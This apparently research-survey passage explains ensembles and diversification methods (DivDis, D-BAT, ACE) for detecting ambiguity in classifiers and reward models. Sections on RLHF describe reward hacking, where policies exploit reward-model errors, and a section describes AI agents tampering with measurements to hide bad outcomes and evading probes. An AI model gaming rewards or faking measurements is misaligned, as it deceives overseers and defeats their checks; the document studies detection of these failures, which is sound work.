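This can catch the ambiguity in the comment example. Each comment gets two features, one for the word and one for the attack, set to 1 if present and 0 if absent. These replace the embedding differences in the formula. All 1,000 comments are either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so they provide no information about the direction in which one feature rises and the other falls. With λ = 0.01, u is 0.05 for a comment with both features and 7.1 for a comment with only the word. Retraining a linear head with new seeds could miss this ambiguity, because training from small random weights would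 give the two features almost equal weight every time. *RewardUQ* penalises its heads for moving far from their random starting weights, to keep them diverse.

### Why raw reward scores mislead

Reward models have a trap that safety classifiers do not. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) depends on the prompt alone, then for any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y) - r'(x,y') = r(x,y) + C(x) - r(x,y') - C(x) = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

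The labels therefore don't determine C(x), so each of K models can learn a different C(x). Those differences add to the spread of the raw scores but don't affect any ranking.

Here are two reward models scoring two responses to each of two prompts:

| | Model A | Model B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first response | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 1, second response | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
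| Prompt 1, difference | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, first response | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2, second response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2, difference | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Sorting by the spread of raw scores would wrongly rank prompt 1 far above prompt 2. On prompt 1, both models give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, while on prompt 2, model A gives the first response a 73% chance and model B gives it 27%.

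Confidence intervals built from raw scores have the same problem. For its ensemble of heads, *RewardUQ* uses each response's mean score plus or minus two standard deviations as its interval, then compares the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. For prompt 1, this would give a range from almost 0 to almost 1 for the chance that the first response wins, although both models give 0.73.

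*RewardUQ* guards against this with a penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues on the sum of each pair's scores. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked, though its search for the best settings turned the penalty off for some base models. The penalty applies only to the training pairs, so it does not guarantee the same effect on new prompts.

It is safer to compute the difference between two responses' scores within each model before comparing the models. With more than two responses, we can subtract each model's average score over the same set of responses to the prompt. Rescaling each model's scores as a whole is not enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that measured disagreement between several judges still contains a term for each judge's offset on a particular prompt.

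The Laplace formula needs the same correction. Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the comparisons provide no information about it, and it inflates u for a single response. Replacing z with the difference between the two responses' embeddings gives the uncertainty about their ranking.

### Twenty-five reward models from 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, which makes it possible to separate the effects of pretraining seeds from those of fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often two of these reward models disagreed about which of two responses from a language model to the same prompt was better.

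| Model size | Summaries, different pretraining seed | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different pretraining seed | Dialogue, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 18.9% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| 770 million | 22.0% | 11.4% | 19.0% | 12.6% |
| 3 billion | 21.9% | 14.1% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

Models with the same pretraining seed conflicted only half to three quarters as often as models with different pretraining seeds, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss much of the ambiguity. On summaries, average accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest models to 71% for the largest, but disagreement across pretraining seeds also rose slightly.

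The disagreement mattered more when a reward model had chosen among many responses. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summaries was 2.21 points higher than for a single random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the model that chose the summaries, and models with the same pretraining seed shared some of its errors.

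Averaging the scores of five models reduced these errors. A larger reward model rated summaries chosen by a single reward model above ordinary output from the language model that generated them 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for summaries chosen by five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for those chosen by five models with different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, ranked the three methods in the same order.

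### Comparing the cheaper methods

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four of the methods that need less computation: 20 heads on a frozen model, eight LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks, and a linear head with a Laplace approximation. The dropout method uses a language model trained directly on the preferences and treats its probabilities as rewards. The models come from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from a Skywork series of up to 8 billion that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The comparison includes LoRA and dropout only for models of up to 4 billion parameters, because both needed so much computation.

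Each method learned from three preference datasets in turn, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and then faced RewardBench 1. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two responses' scores do not overlap. *RewardUQ* then ranks the methods with a score that rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident errors:

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

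T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right (500 confidently) and 200 wrong (40 confidently). Its score is 500/840 − 40/360, or about 0.48.

The linear head scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the model frozen did much better on the Skywork models than on the generic Qwen3 models, where LoRA and dropout outperformed them. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

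The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate on average. For the two Qwen3 models examined in detail, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1 for every method, and violations of the confidence bounds averaged less than 0.01. But on generic Qwen3 models, the bounds from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable at 32 billion parameters.

The ranking score is only a rough guide for detecting ambiguity. In the example above, the model is unsure about 460 pairs, and 160 of these are errors. A reviewer who read only those pairs would find 80% of the errors, and 35% of the pairs they read would be errors, compared with 20% overall. The 80% and 35% figures are more useful than the ranking score to a team planning a review, and two models with the same ranking score can differ on both.

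The advice to start from a model already trained on preferences also has a drawback. All 20 heads on a Skywork model inherit whatever it learned from its 26 million pairs. If those pairs favoured long answers, all the heads might too, and they would then agree about length even if a dataset of 62,000 new pairs didn't show whether longer answers are better.

### Training a language model against an ensemble

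In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. *RewardUQ* did not test its methods in this setting, which is much harder for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a policy optimised against a reward model starts to produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so the reward model's accuracy on those data no longer guarantees good results. Reward hacking is when the policy gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

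An uncertainty penalty is meant to discourage this. The policy receives the ensemble's average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation across the ensemble, so it gains less from responses on which the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on the dialogue task with reward models of 220 million parameters. The table shows the score that their larger reward model gave the trained policy. A second penalty, with strength λ, keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a lower λ lets it drift further.

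| Reward given to the policy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, average | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, average minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Five pretraining seeds, average | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, average minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

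Varying the pretraining seed helped much more than the uncertainty penalty. At the lowest λ, the penalty slightly improved results for the fine-tuning seeds but worsened them for the pretraining seeds. Every method did worse at λ = 0.025 than at 0.05, so the ensembles delayed reward hacking but did not end it. Larger reward models did better on this measure, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

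The prompt-only term can also weaken an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 for one response and 2 for another, and the penalty subtracts the standard deviation. The second response then loses 1 point more than the first. If each model also adds its own independent constant to every score for that prompt, and those constants have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviations of the scores become √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20. The second response then loses only about 0.15 points more than the first.

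Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, consider ensembles too resource-intensive to run during training and propose a penalty that needs only one reward model. They use GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how many standard deviations it scores above the group's average. In their example, a group of four responses has an average score of 9. A concise, useful answer that scores 8 gets a reward of −0.15, while a padded one that scores 20 gets +1.66. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and the policy learns less from responses with a wide range.

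They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three datasets. But the guarantee for these ranges assumes that new responses resemble the ones used to calibrate them, and optimising a policy breaks that assumption. The width of a range also depends on how much ratings vary for similar responses, so it may reflect label noise as well as ambiguity.

Few recent experiments directly test whether disagreement still reveals errors after this kind of optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve grade-school maths problems using scores from several language-model evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined score kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the solution was wrong. Reward models retrained on the same labels, which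 this experiment did not use, would probably share even more errors.

Afrin and Shihab used reward models to select answers rather than to train a policy. They had five reward models score 32 candidate solutions to each maths problem, all from a small language model that solved 3% of problems per attempt. At least one candidate was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but the candidate with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than a single model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. An uncertainty penalty and four other ways of choosing or combining models showed no clear advantage over the plain average.

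In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. If every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ, then J models are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A value of 1.5 for four models implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level no number of further models would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat better. They measured errors against another learned reward model, and mistakes in that reference look like errors shared by all four.

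By contrast, *POETS* (2026) reports an almost perfect correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its squared error, using policies trained for tasks such as designing molecules. But those policies keep receiving rewards for the molecules they currently propose, whereas in ordinary RLHF the human labels stay fixed while the policy's outputs move away from the labeled examples.

### When every model makes the same mistake

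Retrained models tend to learn the same simple features, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Detecting one insult word is much easier than recognising an attack in ordinary language. If a team retrained a classifier 20 times on the 1,000 comments, all 20 models might learn the word rule, and the 10% of traffic for which the labels don't determine the answer would not rank high for disagreement.

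Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind in their ensembles of pretraining seeds. In the human dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were formatted as lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. The human data slightly favored longer summaries, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, and varying the pretraining seed helped little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

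Afrin and Shihab show why more careful statistics on the same scores cannot fix this. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c that they all share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across the models. The shared error does not appear in the disagreement at all. Take five models whose errors are entirely independent, with a variance of 1. Their disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of their average error is 0.2. Now take five models with a shared error of variance 1 and individual errors of variance 0.1. Their disagreement is only 0.08, but the variance of their average error is 1.02. The ensemble that looks ten times more certain has about five times the error variance.

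Searching for high-scoring responses makes the shared error worse. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the highest score among K candidates is too high by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the models' average error. With 32 candidates, this limit is 1.2 points for the independent models and 2.7 for the models with the shared error.

The models' scores alone cannot show whether all the models share an error. If every model rates long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if the models were accurate and people valued long answers by that extra point. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human labels on answers where length and quality diverge. Those answers are hard to find if all the models agree on them, so some methods train models to disagree.

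## Training models to disagree on unlabelled inputs

Methods that train models to disagree require them to fit the human labels but give different answers from each other on a set of unlabelled inputs. These inputs come from deployment or a similar source, so they can contain combinations of features that the labelled examples lack.

Lee, Yao and Finn introduced one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues developed another, D-BAT, at about the same time (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022). Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues described a third, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025).

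### Why ordinary ensembles miss the conflict

When two features coincide in every labelled example, retraining with new seeds can fail to reveal the ambiguity because the models all use the features in a similar way. Sometimes every model learns the easier feature. Pagliardini and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. The classifiers learned the colours and scored only 12.3% on digits with random colours, where guessing would score 10%. In other cases, every model uses a similar mixture of the features, as Lee and colleagues found with independently trained models on a simple task with three input features.

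Lee and colleagues measured how much this similarity hurts accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird images. The labelled images show waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land, so a classifier can get every label right by looking at the background. Their measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Using extra labels to pick the better of the ensemble's two models raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing.

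The unlabelled inputs make the search for a different rule manageable. In the running example, we might have 10,000 unlabelled comments from the platform, of which 600 contain the insult word but no attack and 400 contain an attack but not the insult word. We can treat two rules as the same if they give the same answers on all 10,000. This lets us ignore many questions that don't matter in practice, such as whether the policy covers a 5,000-word comment if nobody posts one. The word rule and the attack rule still count as different because they disagree on 1,000 comments.

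All three methods minimise a sum of the form

$$\text{loss on the labelled inputs} + \lambda \times \text{penalty on the unlabelled inputs}$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. To compare the penalties, suppose that 3,600 of the 10,000 comments contain both the word and an attack and 5,400 contain neither. The word rule then flags 42% of the comments and the attack rule flags 40%.

### DivDis: independent predictions

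DivDis trains several heads on one shared network and penalises each pair of heads for the mutual information between their answers. For two heads this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares for each head separately. The penalty is zero when the answers are statistically independent, which means that one head's answer to a comment provides no information about the other's.

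Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads' answers statistically independent rather than opposite, because two heads can give opposite answers while using the same feature. If one head answers according to whether a word is present, a second head that always gives the opposite answer still depends entirely on that word. They also add an optional term that keeps each head's share of positive answers close to an expected value. Without this term, a head could satisfy the independence penalty by giving every unlabelled input the same answer.

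In the comment example, independence requires too much disagreement. Two independent heads that flag 42% and 40% of comments would conflict on

$$0.42 \times 0.60 + 0.58 \times 0.40 = 48\%$$

of them, but the word and attack rules conflict on only 10%. The penalty is 0.68 if both heads use the word rule, 0.36 if one uses the word and the other the attack, and zero if they are independent. It therefore pushes the heads apart in the right direction but keeps pushing after they have separated. The labels provide some resistance, since most of the extra conflicts would have to fall on comments that look like labelled ones.

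After training, Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the inputs where the heads differ most, since these labels are informative, and then keep the most accurate head. They tested this on Waterbirds-CC and on CelebA-CC, a set of photographs of faces in which hair colour coincides with gender. DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution had better worst-group accuracy than two fine-tuning methods with 128. One added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. Neither used the unlabelled images, so the comparison reflects the value of those images as well as of the labels.

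### D-BAT: maximum disagreement

D-BAT trains its models one after another. The first model trains normally. The second fits the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input x:

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = -\log\big(p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x) + p_1(1 \mid x)\,p_2(0 \mid x)\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own predicted probabilities. The penalty is zero only if the models give different answers with certainty on every unlabelled input.

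The second model is trained to disagree with the first as much as possible because the greatest disagreement limits how wrong the first model can be. The first model's error rate in deployment is how often it disagrees with the correct rule. If the correct rule is in the near-optimal set, this rate cannot exceed the first model's greatest disagreement with any member of the set. In the comment example, the word rule's greatest disagreement is 10%, with the attack rule. A trained second model may not reach the maximum, so the first model's error rate could be higher than the measured disagreement.

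Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT finds the missing feature in a simple case. In that case, two yes-or-no features always match in the labelled data, the first model uses one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations that the labelled data lack. The best second model then uses the other feature. To meet these conditions, the platform would have to remove everything except word-only and attack-only comments from its unlabelled data.

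On ordinary traffic, the penalty favours a worse pair of models over the correct one. If one model follows the word rule and the other the attack rule, each with 99% confidence, the average penalty is about 3.5. Replacing the attack-rule model with one that gives every comment a 50% chance of being a violation lowers the penalty to 0.69, although the replacement has learned nothing about attacks.

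A small weight on the penalty can prevent this. Consider comments with both the word and an attack, and suppose they are equally common in the labelled and unlabelled data, their labels are correct, and the first model is certain that they are violations. If the second model gives them a probability q of being violations, it minimises

$$-\log q - \lambda \log(1-q)$$

which gives q = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the second model becomes completely unsure about comments that the labels had settled, while with λ = 0.01 it remains 99% confident. According to Daniels and colleagues, the developers of D-BAT found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

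### ACE: selective disagreement

ACE penalises agreement only on the unlabelled inputs where the heads already differ most. The user sets a lower bound on the disagreement rate, meaning the share of unlabelled inputs on which the competing concepts conflict. (Daniels and colleagues call this the "mix rate".) With two heads, training then works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled input, compute the probability that the first head passes it and the second flags it, and the probability of the reverse.
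2. For each of these two patterns, select the k inputs with the highest probability. By default, k is half the lower bound times the number of inputs.
3. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers on the selected inputs, with no penalty on the rest.
4. Repeat with a new selection for each batch, raising the bound gradually from zero.

If T₀₁ and T₁₀ are the two sets of selected inputs, the penalty is

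$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log p_1(0 \mid x) - \log p_2(1 \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(1 \mid x) - \log p_2(0 \mid x)\big]$$

With a bound of 8%, ACE would select 400 of the 10,000 comments for each pattern. There are 600 word-only and 400 attack-only comments, so the correct pair of rules can satisfy the penalty completely. A bound of 10% would be slightly too high, even though that is the true rate, because ACE would select 500 comments for each pattern and only 400 attack-only comments exist.

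For uneven cases like this, Daniels and colleagues offer a variant that selects the strongest conflicts from both patterns together. The variant would allow a bound of 10%, but it would also accept a different pair of rules, one that flags comments with either feature and one that flags only comments with both. That pair conflicts on the same 1,000 comments, so it detects the ambiguity just as well. But neither rule is the attack rule, so the pair would not help a platform that hoped to keep one of the two heads as its classifier.

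The table shows how much disagreement each penalty requires before it reaches its minimum, compared with the 1,000 comments that are ambiguous.

| Method | Conflicts needed among 10,000 comments | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | about 4,840 | 3,840 |
| D-BAT | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | at least 5,000 | 4,000 |
| ACE, bound of 8% | at least 800 | none |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two heads. The correct pair of concepts minimises the DivDis penalty only when the two concepts disagree at the rate expected if they were independent, which is 50% if each applies to half the inputs. It minimises the D-BAT penalty only when they always disagree, and the ACE penalty whenever the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true rate. Training may still not find the correct pair, since other pairs may reach the same minimum.

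Two of the six ACE authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research. The paper describes the algorithm as "patent pending", which matters to anyone planning to use it commercially.

### Tests at disagreement rates from 0.1 to 1.0

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which two features coincide completely in the labelled data. They tested disagreement rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 in the unlabelled data, and measured how well the two heads recovered both features. They ran ACE with a bound of 0.1 and again with a bound of 0.5.

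The results largely matched the theory. At a rate of 0.1, ACE with the lower bound did best, but its results worsened as the rate rose. ACE with the higher bound did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower rates. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both did worse the further the rate was from those values. At the platform's rate of 10%, the choice of method therefore matters, and ACE works only if the user sets a low bound.

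The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tuned the weight of each penalty at the datasets' usual rates, typically close to 0.5, and kept it for the other rates. D-BAT's two models each trained for half the usual number of passes, with half the batch size, because they needed separate networks. Only one of the six datasets contained text. It consists of sentence pairs, and in the labelled data a negation word appears in every contradictory pair and no others. This resembles the comment example, with a negation word in place of the insult and a contradiction in place of the attack.

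A further test used the standard Waterbirds images, where some labelled examples do break the link between bird and background. One head should learn to classify the bird and the other the background. To detect ambiguity, the heads should disagree exactly when the bird and background conflict. They can fail to do this on an image only if at least one head misclassifies its own feature, so the failure rate is at most the sum of the two heads' error rates.

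| Method | Accuracy on bird | Accuracy on background | Upper limit on misleading agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 16.5% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 37.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 71.1% |

DivDis and ACE with the higher bound recognise birds almost equally well, which is what most papers on these methods measure. They differ much more in how well the second head learned the background, and a check for ambiguity depends on learning both the bird and the background. ACE also needed a suitable bound, because bird and background conflict on about half of the unlabelled images and a bound of 0.1 left most of these conflicts out of the penalty.

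### Detecting tampered measurements

The test that most closely resembles AI oversight is detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI agent alters the measurements people use to check its work. In trusted examples, the measurements are accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome is good. In untrusted examples, the agent may have faked the measurements to hide a bad outcome, so a detector has to tell real successes from fake ones.

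Daniels and colleagues used the "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories" datasets from an existing benchmark, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. About 10% of the untrusted examples had fake successes, so they set ACE's bound to 0.1. They used only one pattern of conflict, in which the measurements look good but the outcome is bad, because the agents never tamper when the outcome is good.

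The score is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | within about 0.01 of the probe | below the probe, well above the baselines |
| DivDis | between ACE and the baselines | between ACE and the baselines, further behind ACE |
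| Two baselines | lowest | lowest |

One baseline was a classifier trained only on the trusted examples, and the other was a model trained to predict whether all the measurements would look good. The probe performed best on both datasets, but it used information that ACE and DivDis did not. It learned from untrusted examples in which the measurements contradicted one another, which happens when an agent tampers with only some of them. A more capable agent might leave no such contradictions, and then only methods that don't rely on them would still apply.

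These scores are sensitive to details of the set-up. The benchmark's creators reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because of random initialisation and data order, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

### Where diversification fails

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found three problems with DivDis and D-BAT. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The researchers assumed that the user could always pick the best of the trained models, so their results are an upper limit on what the methods would achieve in practice.

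The first problem, which ACE later addressed, was that each method worked best at a particular disagreement rate. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates, and changing the weight of the penalty or the number of models did not recover the lost accuracy.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the network's design and pretraining. Replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home (a set of images of everyday objects). No combination was best on both datasets, and the one with the highest score on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did poorly in every case.

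The best network also changed with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled images to go with the same labelled images, and trained D-BAT with two types of network. A simple multilayer network scored 89% with the first set and 55% with the second. A ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 57% with the first and 77% with the second. Guessing would score 50%. A team that finds a good network using one sample of comments can't assume it will work as well with another.

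Adding more models did not help. Benoit and colleagues increased the number of models from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT stayed at 57.1%, while DivDis fell from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

They also prove that diversity alone cannot guarantee a good model. For n unlabelled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the labels, where any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is correct on more than half. The comment example shows this for n = 2. Suppose the unlabelled inputs are one word-only comment and one attack-only comment, and the attack rule is correct. The other three rules all fit the labels, but each pair agrees on at most one comment and none of the three gets both right.

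This result is a smaller problem for detecting ambiguity than for finding an accurate model. The three wrong rules still conflict on both comments, so an operator who compared the rules would know to ask about both comments. The network's effect is more serious, because a second model that has learned an irrelevant feature will conflict with the first on the wrong inputs.

ACE addresses only the first of these criticisms, and only in part. Its bound can suit different disagreement rates, but the user still has to choose it. Daniels and colleagues used one type of pretrained network for each dataset, so their results don't show whether ACE is less sensitive to the choice of network. They also used two heads throughout. F heads can conflict in 2^F − 2 patterns, which is 2 for two heads, 14 for four and 254 for eight. Dividing a bound of 10% evenly among 14 patterns would leave about 0.7% of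 the inputs for each.

Two models may be too few for real data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that DivDis and D-BAT, as usually applied with two models, would do badly on the paper's test images, which contain four features that each predict the label. With two safety classifiers, for example, one could rely on the word and the other on the attack, while both ignored threats and sarcasm.

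### Reward models and guardrails

None of these experiments trained models to disagree on human preference data or on a guardrail's policy labels. Apart from the measurement tampering test, they mostly used images, and the main language model was BERT (2018). Recent work on groups of reward models has had other aims. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ordinary ensemble of ten reward heads that share a partly trained model and learn from the same preference data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight deliberately different reward models to match the share of annotators who preferred each response, so the models represent disagreement between people rather than different ways to extend the same labels.

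The penalties would need little change to work on reward models, because a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities make it a yes-or-no classifier of pairs. A language model can generate any number of responses, so unlabelled pairs are easy to produce. To separate length from accuracy, for example, each new pair would contain a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

If the responses in each pair are randomly ordered, each reward model prefers the first about half the time. Swapping the responses turns one pattern of conflict between two models into the other, so ACE's even split between the two patterns would be correct by construction. However, the independence that DivDis encourages would still require the models to conflict on 50% of pairs. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different pretraining seeds conflicted on only about 20%. That figure may underestimate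 the true ambiguity, but it suggests that DivDis would often require too much conflict.

The nearest experiment with rewards used the video game *CoinRun*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. On new levels with the coin in random places, the agent collected it 59% of the time, hardly more than the 55.5% of a simple program that always moved right. An earlier version of ACE used unlabelled images from 50 new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels.

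This example shows the whole process on a small scale, from finding the ambiguity to resolving it with a single answer. But the game had one obvious pair of competing goals, and the paper, which describes ACE as a proprietary algorithm, tested no other game. Two reward models trained on preference data could differ in many more ways, most of which might not matter to anyone.

### Choosing the unlabelled inputs

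The unlabelled inputs must include cases where the competing features conflict. Comments from the same source as the platform's original 1,000 include no such cases, so any disagreement on them would be unrelated to the choice between the word rule and the attack rule. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance as the features came to coincide in the unlabelled data as well as the labelled data.

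The unlabelled inputs don't have to match deployment exactly, but a mismatch can reduce accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Accuracy was 73% when the unlabelled images were of the same kind, but 58% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. On another dataset, which joined digits to pictures of clothes, a similar change reduced accuracy only from 95% to 89%.

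Rare conflicts are a particular problem for guardrails, where an important kind of ambiguous input might make up 1% of traffic or less. The lowest rate Daniels and colleagues tested was 10%. They trained with 64 unlabelled inputs per batch, and at a rate of 1%, about 53% of such batches would contain no relevant input. If ACE had to select at least one conflict from each batch, it would often select an input that isn't ambiguous. Larger batches would help, as would sampling more of the traffic that is likely to be ambiguous, such as comments whose moderation decisions users have appealed.

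### Signs of artificial disagreement

A model trained to disagree can do so for reasons unrelated to the policy. The simplest is that it learns to recognise the unlabelled data. If all the labelled comments date from last year and the unlabelled ones mention this year's news, a head could follow the labels on old comments and contradict the other head on new ones. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails in this way when the two datasets are easier to tell apart than a second feature is to learn. We can test for this by checking whether the heads agree on new comments that closely resemble labelled ones. For example, they should agree on a new comment that contains both the word and an attack, because the labels already show how to classify such comments.

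Held-out labels provide another check. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five models on ImageNet with their own variant of D-BAT, which encourages disagreement on difficult training images. In one group, the models gave five different answers to almost every ordinary validation image. At most one of the five answers can be right, so the models' average accuracy on those images was at most 20%, compared with 85% for a single ordinary model. The group was still useful for detecting corrupted images, but its members no longer fit the labels well enough to count as competing models.

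Models can also disagree too little. In the same study, the original D-BAT penalty had almost no effect, with an average of 1.11 different answers per validation image, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each network, and they trained the models simultaneously, which Pagliardini and colleagues had found unstable. D-BAT might therefore still work at this scale with a different training setup, but the result shows that adding a penalty doesn't guarantee diversity.

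Repeating the training with different bounds also helps. With ACE, the penalty on held-out data should stay low until the bound passes the true disagreement rate, then rise as the heads have to conflict on unambiguous inputs. Daniels and colleagues found that this gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderately strong one on realistic images. However, they used the true disagreement rates to set the threshold for a rise, and a platform would not know those rates. If the share of conflicts follows the bound from 5% to 10% to 20% and the penalty does not rise, the heads have probably learned to differ in an irrelevant way.

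Teney and colleagues try to prevent artificial disagreement during training. Their method trains each model to respond to different changes in an input, but penalises sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural inputs, such as a change in one isolated pixel. They tested it on images and on questions about images. An equivalent for comments would need a good description of how real comments vary, so that the models differed over meaning rather than stray punctuation.

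The last check is to read the comments on which the heads disagree. If they contain the insult word without an attack, or an attack without the word, a moderator can recognise the question and answer it. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can instead fit the labels but disagree because of unrelated features. If the comments have nothing recognisable in common, or change completely when the training is repeated with a new seed, reviewing them is a poor use of moderators' time.

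## Testing whether a given input is ambiguous

Training models to disagree gives moderators a list of comments worth reading. Sometimes they instead want to know whether the labels determine the answer for a single comment, perhaps because its writer has appealed. To test this directly, we refit the classifier, requiring it to change its answer to that comment, and count how many more of the original labels it gets wrong. If the number doesn't rise, the labels support both answers equally well.

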